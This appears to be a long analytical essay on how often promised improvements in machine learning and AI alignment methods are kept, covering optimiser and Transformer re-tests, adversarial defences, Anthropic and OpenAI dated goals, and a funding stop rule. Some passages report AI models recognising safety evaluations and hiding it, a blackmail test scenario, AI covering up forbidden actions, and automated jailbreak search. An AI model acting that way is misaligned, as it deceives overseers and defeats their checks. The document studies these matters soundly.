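Researchers have re-tested two kinds of improvement about five years apart, so we can see whether the odds of a promise being kept have changed. One is the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared 15 popular optimisers on eight problems, using 53,760 training runs. Newer methods did not significantly and consistently beat Adam, an established optimiser. Schmidt and colleagues noted that the only evidence for most optimisers came from the work that introduced them.

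In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, a later version of Adam, on language models. Developers had typically claimed that their optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Part of the claimed speedup again came from a poorly tuned baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

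Even that gain may be smaller in practice. Wen and colleagues measured speed by the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. The fastest optimisers also use more compute per step, although good implementations can keep the increase under 10%. A model that needs 1/1.1, or 91%, of the text at close to 1.1 times the compute per step saves almost nothing. If the increase is only 2%, the developer saves about 7% of the compute, which is a lot of money on a very expensive training run. So the gain was smaller than promised but still useful, and a success criterion based only on whether the original claim held would miss that.

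The later study also shows the risk of treating the earlier one as a reason to stop developing optimisers. The optimisers that did best, such as Muon and Soap, multiply the updates by whole matrices instead of adjusting each weight separately. Muon appeared in 2024, and developers used a variant of it to train the large model Kimi K2. Schmidt and colleagues had written that there were already enough optimisers, but they had also encouraged work on structurally new ones.

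Researchers who re-test methods also disagree with one another. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that some methods beat AdamW for some lengths of training, while others were consistently worse. It ranked a method called Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues found the opposite, and suspect that the difference comes mostly from how much text each group processed per step. A single re-test can therefore misjudge a method, as a single test by its inventors can.

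Researchers have also retested proposed improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of proposed changes in one model of about 223 million parameters, with fixed training settings. Most changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same code that Narang's team used.

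Fixed settings could be unfair to a method that needs its own, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 further configurations of one example, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on the first attempt, and the best was still worse than the ordinary Transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that the implementation was correct. Tuning might still have rescued some other change, but Narang and colleagues argued that a truly useful change should work without special settings.

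A 2026 update by Zhao, Lu and colleagues, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, scoring each by its average over 12 tasks. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much its score varies by chance. Six changes did better than chance would usually explain, and two still did after a correction for testing 19 changes at once. One of those two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

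By a looser standard, more of the 19 changes look like successes. Seven changes with positive scores at 1.2 billion parameters also beat the baseline at 3 billion. The best one at 3 billion had ranked only seventh at 1.2 billion, but Zhao and colleagues ran most of these changes only once at the larger size, so they draw no conclusions about the ranking. They also acknowledge that some changes may need a different recipe or much larger models. The inventors of one failed change had reported gains on a model with 671 billion parameters, a size Zhao's team couldn't test.

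Language-model reasoning, a newer area, has a similar record. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared recent methods with well-tuned baselines and found that many of the reported gains did not hold up well.

AI can now do some of the re-testing. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies in leading scientific journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method. They had Claude Opus 5 write a reasonable baseline for each task. The baselines could not use pretrained networks or graphics processors, and the code had to run within 30 minutes. They scored each baseline on a scale where a trivial guess, such as always predicting the average, gets 0 and the published method gets 1. The median score was 0.955, and the baseline matched or beat the published method on 12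 tasks.

The figure of 12 is rough, because the instructions Claude could read gave the published score for most tasks, and the team could not always reconstruct a task exactly. It also means that 24 published methods stayed ahead of the baseline, and on six tasks the baseline recovered less than half of the published method's advantage. Any funder's test should include a baseline that takes half an hour of computing, which a method can clearly beat.

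### Average performance and worst cases

The record is worst for defences against adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine defences, of which two held up fully and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13, and none held up. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defences for language models, and none held up. In total, two of the 34 defences held up fully. Carlini took part in all three reviews, so they are not fully independent, and the reviewers may have chosen defences that they expected to break.

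The history of scaling suggests that more scale reliably improves average performance but improves worst-case guarantees much less reliably. Training lowers the average error over many examples, so more of it should help on a typical example, but a guarantee has to cover every input, including the ones an attacker searches for. Suppose a larger model fails on one in 10,000 hostile prompts instead of one in 1,000, a tenfold improvement. An attacker who can try 100,000 different prompts still expects ten successes, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is above 99.99%.

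The pattern has exceptions, since scale can help with worst cases. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues found that image classifiers' accuracy under attack rises predictably with model size, data and computing power. They raised the best result on a standard set of small images from about 71% to 74%, but estimated that accuracy would level off near 90% and that scaling much further towards that level was impractical. In early 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that letting reasoning models think for longer made many attacks less successful, though not all. It is therefore more credible to promise a lower failure rate than no failures.

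Average performance does not always rise with size, however. Ian McKenzie and colleagues (2023) collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, although performance on some of them later recovered in even larger models. Scaling also has a much better record for language models themselves than for the tools people apply to them. Most SAE designs in *SAEBench*, for instance, got worse at detecting concepts as they grew. A supporter of an alignment method therefore can't assume it will improve with size as reliably as language models do without showing that the score that matters for the method also rises.

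### Cases that nobody counts

Several biases affect any success rate estimated from these histories. People remember neural networks because they worked, but few write histories of methods that had loyal supporters and disappeared. Abandoned methods may also never be re-tested. Schmidt and colleagues listed more than a hundred optimisers and tested only 15 of the most popular, so their study doesn't show how the rest would have done. If people dropped most of the others because they disappointed, the share of successes among all methods is lower than among the re-tested ones.

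Some biases make the record look worse than it is. Re-testers tend to choose areas where they already suspect a problem. Successes also drop out of later counts because they become standard. Narang and colleagues found that SwiGLU and RMS normalisation improved the Transformer. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues included both in their baseline, so the 19 changes they tested had to beat an already improved model.

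Most of the re-tests also covered a slightly different kind of claim. The inventors of a new optimiser said that it already worked, whereas a promissory note starts from a failure, so one would expect notes to come true less often. However, a note can be much narrower, and winning on one fixed set of prompts by next June may be easier than improving all Transformers.

### Turning the counts into an estimate

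Suppose, as an illustration, that a funder lists ten past promises that resemble the one on the desk and finds that two came true. The raw share is 0.2, but ten cases are few, and the raw share behaves badly at the extremes. If none of the ten had come true, it would put the chance of success at zero. A common remedy, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With *m* of *n* promises kept, the estimate is

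(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Two successes in ten cases give an estimate of 3/12, or 0.25, and no successes in ten give 1/12, or about 0.08. The formula assumes that, before anyone looks at the cases, every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *m* successes in *n* cases, the weight on each rate is proportional to *p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *m*), and the average of *p* under those weights is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten cases still leave the true rate very uncertain. After two successes in ten, the same weights give a 90% chance that it lies between about 8% and 47%.

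The table applies the formula to the cases in this section. The figures are illustrative because each row depends on a judgment about what counts as a kept promise, and the cases within a row are not independent.

| Reference class | Kept | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and language-model scaling | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Published deep-learning methods that stayed ahead of an automatic baseline (Ellington and colleagues) | 24 | 36 | 0.66 |
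| Transformer changes ahead of the baseline at both sizes (Zhao and colleagues) | 7 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Transformer changes with a meaningful gain in the 2021 test, by Zhao's count | about 5 | about 40 | 0.14 |
| Newer GAN objectives that consistently beat the original (Lucic and colleagues) | 0 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Transformer changes with a clear gain at the smaller size that also trained at the larger one (Zhao and colleagues) | 1 | 19 | 0.10 |
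| Defences against adversarial inputs | 2 | 34 | 0.08 |

The top row shows the effect of picking cases because they succeeded. Two rows come from the same 19 Transformer changes, and their estimates differ by a factor of four only because one uses a stricter test. Seven may be too low for the looser test, since Zhao and colleagues did not train every promising change at the larger size.

Before working out the estimate, a funder should choose a row, or build a new one, based on what the note promises. A promise that a new SAE design will beat a probe on typical prompts most resembles the Transformer changes. A promise that a monitor will catch every attempt at deception resembles the adversarial defences, even if the monitor's supporters prefer to cite scaling. If a method's score on the downstream task has already risen at each of several sizes, that record matters more than any of these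 rows.

Unfinished and missing cases can change the estimate further. Suppose that, of the ten promises in the example, two were kept, five failed and three are still open. Counting the open ones as failures gives the 0.25 above. Leaving them out makes the count two of seven and the estimate 0.33, and assuming that all three will be kept makes the count five of ten and the estimate 0.5. If the funder suspects that ten more promises of the same kind were dropped without announcement, and none of them was kept, the count becomes two of 20 and the estimate falls to 0.14. Here 0.25 is a reasonable first guess at the probability that the method will ever deliver, but a funder deciding how long to wait also needs to know how quickly it would.

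## What became of dated promises about alignment methods

Few promises about alignment methods have carried a date, so there is much less to count than for optimisers or Transformers. The best-documented ones come from Anthropic and OpenAI. In nearly every case, the company that made the promise also decided whether it had kept it.

### Anthropic's goal for interpretability

In February 2026 Anthropic published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals for security, preventing misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the goals the company has completed or changed, with the wording of each version, so readers can compare a promise with the company's later account of it.

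The roadmap's only alignment goal was "Upholding Claude's Constitution", named after the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 October. Part of it concerned alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave. Anthropic would aim to use interpretability, which looks inside a model, to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", meaning information that researchers could not get by watching what the model does. It planned to publish its findings in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models, or in its periodic Risk Reports. It had high confidence in the parts of the assessments that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. It warned that interpretability work on a new model might not finish before the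 model's release.

On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal and published a closing statement.

| What Anthropic promised | What it reported on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date within 90 days of a change | Done. In July the company had redefined the 90 days to start when it deploys a model trained on the new text |
| Review a representative sample of training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution | It ran the review, found nothing that existing checks were missing, and stopped doing it routinely |
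| Use both interpretability and other techniques in alignment assessments | Interpretability is now an important part of the method, and all recent system cards include evidence from it |
| Use interpretability to get information that behavioural methods alone would not give | No direct answer |
| Thoroughly challenge its own alignment arguments, probably with models made misaligned on purpose | It did this and published the findings, though less extensively than it had intended |
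| Assess any significantly more capable model before public release, and certain internal models soon after deployment | It reported results for all the models it assessed, without stating whether those were all the models the promise covered |

The important omission is whether interpretability added any information. Anthropic had promised that it would add something, but reported only that it was in use. A system card can include interpretability findings that only repeat the behavioural results. Anthropic did compare its review of training data with its existing checks, and stopped the review because it added nothing to them. (A review that finds nothing may also be insensitive, which Anthropic could have tested by planting some bad examples.) For interpretability, Anthropic should likewise have listed the problems that only interpretability found, or said there were none.

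Some evidence suggests that the answer could have been yes. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release with a tool that translates activations into plain English. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down, and it refused to blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the tool's translations included "safety evaluation context". The tool detected such recognition more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in most of them the model hardly ever wrote it down. Such recognition had already masked misaligned behaviour in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

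The evidence is limited because the tool learns to write descriptions from which a second network can reconstruct the activations, so a description may be plausible but wrong. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, before it set the goal. Depending on what "meaningful" means, the company may have met this part of the goal before announcing it, or may not have met it at all.

Anthropic admitted falling short in challenging its own arguments. It had apparently had high confidence in this part, although it had also written that its earlier exercises were too limited to count as thorough. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Its experience with deliberately harmful training supported only "somewhat unlikely", a weaker conclusion than the "unlikely" it drew from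 its alignment assessment.

Anthropic (2026) said it was retiring the goal while it reflected on which goals are most effective for alignment. Meanwhile, it promised only to keep the public constitution up to date. The revised roadmap has five dated goals, none of them under alignment. Anthropic still lists systematic alignment audits, without a test or date of their own, among the goals it mostly expects to have met by the time its systems can automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

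### A goal met early and a goal with a new date

Anthropic reported much more clearly on a goal about jailbreaks. In February it had promised to build its own method for finding jailbreaks that get past the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. The company set a target date of 1 January 2027, again with moderate confidence.

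Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. It had run an automated system against three generations of classifiers, using the same eight questions it had given to bounty participants. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

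This goal had a competitor to outperform, a shared set of questions and a countable result. The comparison covered only the classifiers for biological weapons, and Anthropic itself made the final judgement that its findings were more substantial overall than the participants'. But outsiders know exactly what the company is claiming, and an auditor with access to the classifiers could repeat the comparison.

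Anthropic also postponed a goal in its security work. It had planned to list by 15 May 2026 what it would need to run its main systems under extreme security, including isolated networks, and to estimate the cost. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that it could first put the resources into a broad set of smaller security improvements. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the goal. It had built prototype environments to measure how much the precautions would reduce productivity, set physical security aside in favour of other work, and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon.

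By 19 October, Anthropic counted four of the February roadmap's eight goals as completed and had retired only one, the alignment goal. The other three were not yet due. One reason may be that the alignment goal set a single date for at least six tasks, so there was no natural label for partial success. It is also easier to tell whether a jailbreak works than whether interpretability has added something meaningful.

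### Whether a company should be able to rewrite its goals

The roadmap belongs to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic described the roadmap's goals as public goals on which it would openly grade itself, not hard commitments. It may change them, but it wrote that it would strive to avoid making them less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve them.

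The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, which leaves outsiders with only trust to rely on. The policy asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and presumably Anthropic judges its own argument. Mowshowitz added that even people who trust Anthropic to judge itself may not want to trust its competitors to do the same. In a companion post, *A Matter of Trust*, he argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. He credited the company with announcing it in advance, but thought the change would make future agreements between companies and governments harder.

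Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign at Anthropic, has defended flexible goals. He argues that the old policy based its requirements on what would make the risk low, without considering whether the company could meet them. For example, it seemed to require that Anthropic protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that in time without a pause or something close to one. He says such goals gave staff little to work towards and created pressure to conclude that the models had not reached the capabilities that would trigger the requirements. He thinks an ambitious but achievable goal works better, because the company will be embarrassed if it misses a goal it announced publicly. He also worries that a fixed commitment can force people to keep doing something that has turned out to be a poor way to reduce risk. He did not claim to know that the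 roadmap would work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related defence in October 2026, when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the new policy in a list of criticisms. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei called the changes necessary for flexibility. Amodei also asked people to consider choices that had cost the company money, such as withholding a class of powerful models from general release between February and June.

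The retired alignment goal partly supports both sides. As the critics feared, a goal disappeared after its deadline, and Anthropic never said whether it had met the hardest part. But anyone can see this because Anthropic published the goal and kept the wording, and it admitted that it had done less than it intended in one area. The change to the security date looks like the flexibility Karnofsky wanted. A reasonable rule would let an organisation change a goal before the deadline if it gives reasons, but require a verdict on the original wording once the deadline has passed.

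Anthropic has already partly accepted such a rule. Its policy requires each Risk Report to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed. These reports appear every three to six months and the last came out in August 2026, so the next is due by February 2027. Anthropic will have to list the retired goal as missed in that report or explain why it wasn't.

### Interpretability that works by 2027

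The retired goal was much weaker than one Anthropic had announced ten months earlier. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that the company aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He added that he would personally "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, and he compared such a tool to an MRI scan.

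The two dates are compatible, since a tool that finds most problems in the models of 2027 could still fall short of a full scan of much more advanced ones. Amodei aimed for the earlier date partly because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them without understanding them. So the company based its target partly on when it would need the method, while his bet was closer to a forecast of when the method would be ready.

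Amodei based his optimism on recent progress. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model and had begun to trace how features combine into steps of reasoning. Some teams had also used interpretability tools successfully in an auditing game. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in the medium-sized model.

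Neel Nanda, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's March 2025 post on SAEs, wrote in a personal capacity that he had once believed interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument was that a deceptive AI can easily fake its outputs but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. Nanda had come to think that this argument applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Interpretability tools miss features, and nobody knows the true answer to check them against. An AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. His main objection was that a researcher may find evidence of deception but would struggle to prove its absence.

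He concluded that current kinds of research, in interpretability or anything else, will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He was not very confident about this, and made an exception for breakthroughs and large numbers of AI researchers, whose effect he felt unable to predict. He still wanted to invest in interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, because it may catch some cases the others miss.

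Nanda roughly defined high reliability as perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, a much higher standard than Amodei's "most". Suppose that behavioural tests catch 90% of deceptive models, an interpretability check catches 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 deceptive models, the tests alone would miss 100 and the two together would miss 40. Interpretability would have detected most of the problems and cut the number of misses by more than half. But 4% would still get through, 40 times the 0.1% implied by Nanda's figure. So Anthropic could meet its 2027 goal on a generous reading of "reliably" and Nanda would still be right.

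By late 2026 Anthropic was pursuing its goal differently. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the company's interpretability team had long focused mainly on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

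Jack Lindsey's reasons were mostly about demand. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and companies needed to find out why. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, gave SAE research lower priority largely because the results had been disappointing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* is also mainly about disappointment. It argues that researchers gave up hoping for one technique that would explain everything, and that the field has since started to feel exciting again.

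The new priorities may bring the 2027 goal closer, since a monitor for misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down would help detect model problems. But nobody can tell whether Anthropic is on schedule. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end, and checking for "most model problems" requires a list of problems, which is hard to draw up when some are unknown. A workable substitute would be to plant, say, 40 problems of different kinds in test models and require auditors with interpretability tools to find more than 20 of them, with few false alarms. Anthropic could still publish a test like this before the end of 2027.

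### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the announcement. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do most of the work.

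In a footnote, OpenAI also said that to succeed, the team would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. This is one of the few dated alignment promises that let outsiders judge whether it had been kept, although OpenAI didn't say who would speak for the community or what would count as convincing it.

The team published its best-known result, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, in December 2023. In May 2024, ten months into the four-year period, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining work to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the share it was promised.

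OpenAI ended the attempt before any research result could settle whether the four-year target was realistic. The promise of computing power was easier to check, but it had no schedule. If OpenAI meant to provide the 20% evenly, the team should have had about 5% in its first year. If it meant to provide most of it near the end, the team could have had too little for years without OpenAI formally breaking its promise. A sponsor that promises resources should therefore set milestones for delivering them, just as researchers set milestones for results.

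### An automated researcher by 2028

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said it might fail completely at this. These targets are for a capability, automating AI research in general, and not for an alignment method. They are relevant because OpenAI's earlier Superalignment plan depended on a similar system, and because OpenAI says it has met one of them.

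In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first target. It defined the intern as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. More than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. This fits the definition, since an intern usually needs help, but OpenAI both wrote the definition and took the measurements. The 2028 target will be harder to grade because a researcher also has to choose good questions, and the intern test has no agreed measure of that.

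If OpenAI meets the 2028 target, some promises about alignment methods will become easier to test. A supporter who says a method needs ten more years of human effort could ask the system to do that work. Checking whether the system's answers can be trusted is itself an alignment problem, which Superalignment was supposed to work on.

### A programme closed without a date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that began working on AI risk long before the large companies did, ended a research programme that had no deadline. In 2017 it started pursuing new research directions, including a search for new foundations for building AI systems that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to ordinary machine learning. MIRI kept most of the results private by default, so outsiders could not check its progress.

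In December 2020, MIRI announced in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the push had "largely failed". Nate Soares, its executive director, said that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, still had enough hope in the work to keep it as their main focus. MIRI had not yet decided what to do instead.

This is a clearer verdict than either company has given on an alignment method, and no deadline forced it. The people running the programme lost confidence in it and said so after about three years. But funders can't count on such candour, and these donors had no way to reach the same conclusion sooner. A scheduled review by an outside reader, bound to secrecy if necessary, would have given them a way.

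### What a small, self-graded record can show

These cases can't support a useful base rate. Five of the seven dated promises in the table below have come due or ended early, and their owners say they kept three. But those three concern jailbreak testing, security and AI research in general. The two about alignment methods, Anthropic's interpretability goal and Superalignment, ended without a test. If both count as failures, the formula used for the machine learning cases gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.25, with a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 2% and 63%. If the findings about test awareness are leniently counted as keeping Anthropic's promise, the estimate doubles to 0.5.

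The choice of cases is also uneven. Three come from a single roadmap, and all are well known. The cases exclude decisions about promises without a public deadline, such as Google DeepMind's decision on SAEs or the decision by ARIA, a British public research funder, to cancel a planned phase of a safety programme.

An organization that grades itself gains from reporting a success and has little reason to invent a failure, so MIRI's verdict and Anthropic's admission that it did less than it intended are easier to believe than a claim of completion. Self-grading is also more reliable when it requires less interpretation. Anthropic had little to interpret when it compared jailbreaks on 24 combinations of question and classifier, but a great deal when it described interpretability as important.

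In these cases, no method lost support because it failed a test written in advance. Superalignment lost its leaders and then its team, Anthropic withdrew its goal so it could reconsider, and MIRI's leaders lost hope. Someone who plans to support a method until it fails a decisive test may never see such a test, so they also need a date on which support ends by default.

| Promise | Made and due | Test | Outcome by late 2026 | Judge |
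|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: interpretability gives "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" | February 2026, due 1 October 2026 | None stated | Retired on 19 October with no verdict on this part and no dated replacement | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: find jailbreaks at least as well as all bounty participants | February 2026, due 1 January 2027 | Comparison with bounty results | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Anthropic |
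| Anthropic: work out what extreme security would require | April 2026, due 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | An inventory with costs and timelines | "Broadly achieved" | Anthropic |
| Amodei: interpretability reliably detects most model problems | April 2025, due "by 2027" | None stated | Open | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's Superalignment: solve the core technical problems in four years | July 2023, due July 2027 | Convince the research community | Team dissolved in May 2024 | Research community, never asked |
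| OpenAI: automated research intern | October 2025, due September 2026 | Tasks that take a skilled person a few days | Met, according to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | October 2025, due March 2028 | No agreed measure | Open | OpenAI |
| MIRI: new research directions | 2017, no date | None public | "Largely failed", December 2020 | MIRI |

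## How long it is reasonable to wait

Based on two promises kept out of ten, the starting probability that a method will ever deliver was 0.25, but a funder can't tell from that figure alone when to stop paying. Around 1970 Lakatos and Feyerabend argued over the closely related question of how long scientists may reasonably stay with a research programme that is doing badly.

### A standard without a deadline

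Lakatos thought scientists should judge a whole research programme, a series of theories built around the same core idea, instead of one theory at a time. When an experiment contradicts the programme's predictions, its supporters keep the core and change the assumptions around it. By Lakatos's definition in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, a programme progresses as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success, and stagnates when it only explains facts that people found by chance or that a rival predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls this a radical revision of Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science.

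One of Lakatos's examples is Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, which progressed very fast after 1913. Later, its formula for the light that simple molecules give off failed, and Bohr's followers replaced the term *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1). The new formula fitted the measurements, but nothing in the theory had led anyone to expect the change. Physicists then moved to wave mechanics, which explained what Bohr's theory had explained and also predicted new effects.

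Lakatos also wanted people to protect young research programmes. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules trailed an established rival for decades, until it explained the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid in 1905. He therefore allowed any programme a few defeats, but never said how many defeats or years were too many.

Feyerabend criticised this gap in *Consolations for the Specialist*. He argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, because an apparent decline may be the start of a much longer advance. But any time limit is open to the same criticism that Lakatos had made of people who reject a theory at its first failure: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Any particular limit is therefore arbitrary, and Feyerabend concluded that the standards were a "verbal ornament".

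Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to work on. In his view, scientists may stay with a stagnating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor record. Taking a risk can be rational, and "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". But Lakatos also wrote that journals should refuse to publish papers that merely defend such a programme, and that research foundations should refuse to fund it. He admitted that these decisions need common sense and can be controversial.

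The reply works for an individual scientist with a salary and a free choice of topic, but it doesn't help the foundation decide when to refuse money. Motterlini opens *For and Against Method*, a collection of Lakatos's and Feyerabend's letters and lectures, with an invented dialogue that paraphrases their arguments. In it, Feyerabend objects that if Lakatos asks only for honesty about the record, a thief may steal as much as he likes provided he admits it. He also objects that if foundations must cut off the money, Lakatos has brought back the compulsion he claimed to have given up.

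Lakatos, as Motterlini presents him, argues that how long to wait on a programme depends on whether a rival is doing better. He thinks it would be useless to decide in the abstract to drop a programme after its thirtieth or fiftieth bad version, but people can compare programmes and give most, though not all, of their resources to the one doing better. He also claims that nobody in the history of physics who stuck with a badly stagnating programme, when a progressing alternative was available, ever turned it around. Feyerabend's counterexample is the idea that the Earth moves, which astronomers had discarded as ridiculous before Copernicus revived it. The reply is that a general idea can return in a new programme without the old programme having recovered.

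The historical claim about how often stagnating programmes recover is weaker than it sounds, because a programme that everyone leaves can't recover, and historians decide with hindsight which programmes were stagnating badly. Neural networks may also be a counterexample outside physics. The claim is still useful because it shifts the dispute to how often recoveries happen, while Feyerabend's argument needs only that they are possible. Forrai, in *Lakatos, Reason and History*, suggests that Lakatos may have lacked the means to answer Feyerabend's scepticism. A funder can answer the narrower question about money with probabilities and costs.

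### The probability after years without success

Suppose a method either can work or can't, and let *p*₀ be the initial probability that it can. If it can, success arrives at a rate λ, so the chance of success in any short period is λ times the length of the period. At a rate of 0.5 a year, a workable method takes two years on average to succeed and has a 39% chance of succeeding in the first year. If the method can't work, it never succeeds, however long the funder waits.

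Take 400 methods with *p*₀ = 0.25, so that 100 can work and 300 can't. After one year, 39 of the workable methods have succeeded and 61 haven't. Someone looking at a method that has not yet succeeded is looking at one of 361, and 61 of those can work, which is 17%. After two years 37 workable methods remain among 337, or 11%. In general, after *t* years without success,

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀*e*^(−λ*t*) / (*p*₀*e*^(−λ*t*) + 1 − *p*₀).

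The numerator is the chance that the method can work but has not succeeded yet. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the method can't work at all.

Failure to deliver is therefore evidence against a method even if no experiment has refuted it, and the evidence is stronger when supporters expected quick results. A supporter who says in January that the fix will take a few months is implying a high λ, so the funder should be much less confident if there is still no fix in December.

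### When to stop

Let *V* be the value of success and *c* the yearly cost, in the same units. Over the next month the funder would pay *c*/12 for a chance of about λ*p*/12 of gaining *V*, so the funder should stop once λ*pV* falls below *c*. Looking one month ahead is enough because *p* can only fall without a success, so if next month isn't worth the money, no later month will be either.

With *V* = 20 and *c* = 1, a year's work is worth 2.5 at the start, about 1.7 after one year without success, and about 1.1 after two. Its value falls to 1, equal to its cost, when *p* is 0.1. By then the odds that the method can work have fallen from 1:3 to 1:9, a third of their starting value. At this success rate that takes ln 3 / 0.5, or about 2.2 years, which is the expiry date.

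A funder who follows this plan has a one-in-six chance of seeing a success before the date. On average it spends 2.0 and gains 3.3, for a net gain of 1.35. One in ten of the methods that reach the expiry date could still have worked, and the funder knowingly gives up on those.

Feyerabend's question now has an answer. A further year after the expiry date would cost 0.98 on average, allowing for an early success, and would return 0.79. The calculation also shows how much precision matters:

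| Funder stops after | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.02 |
| 2 years | 1.34 |
| 2.2 years | 1.35 |
| 3 years | 1.25 |
| 4 years | 0.89 |
| 6 years | −0.22 |

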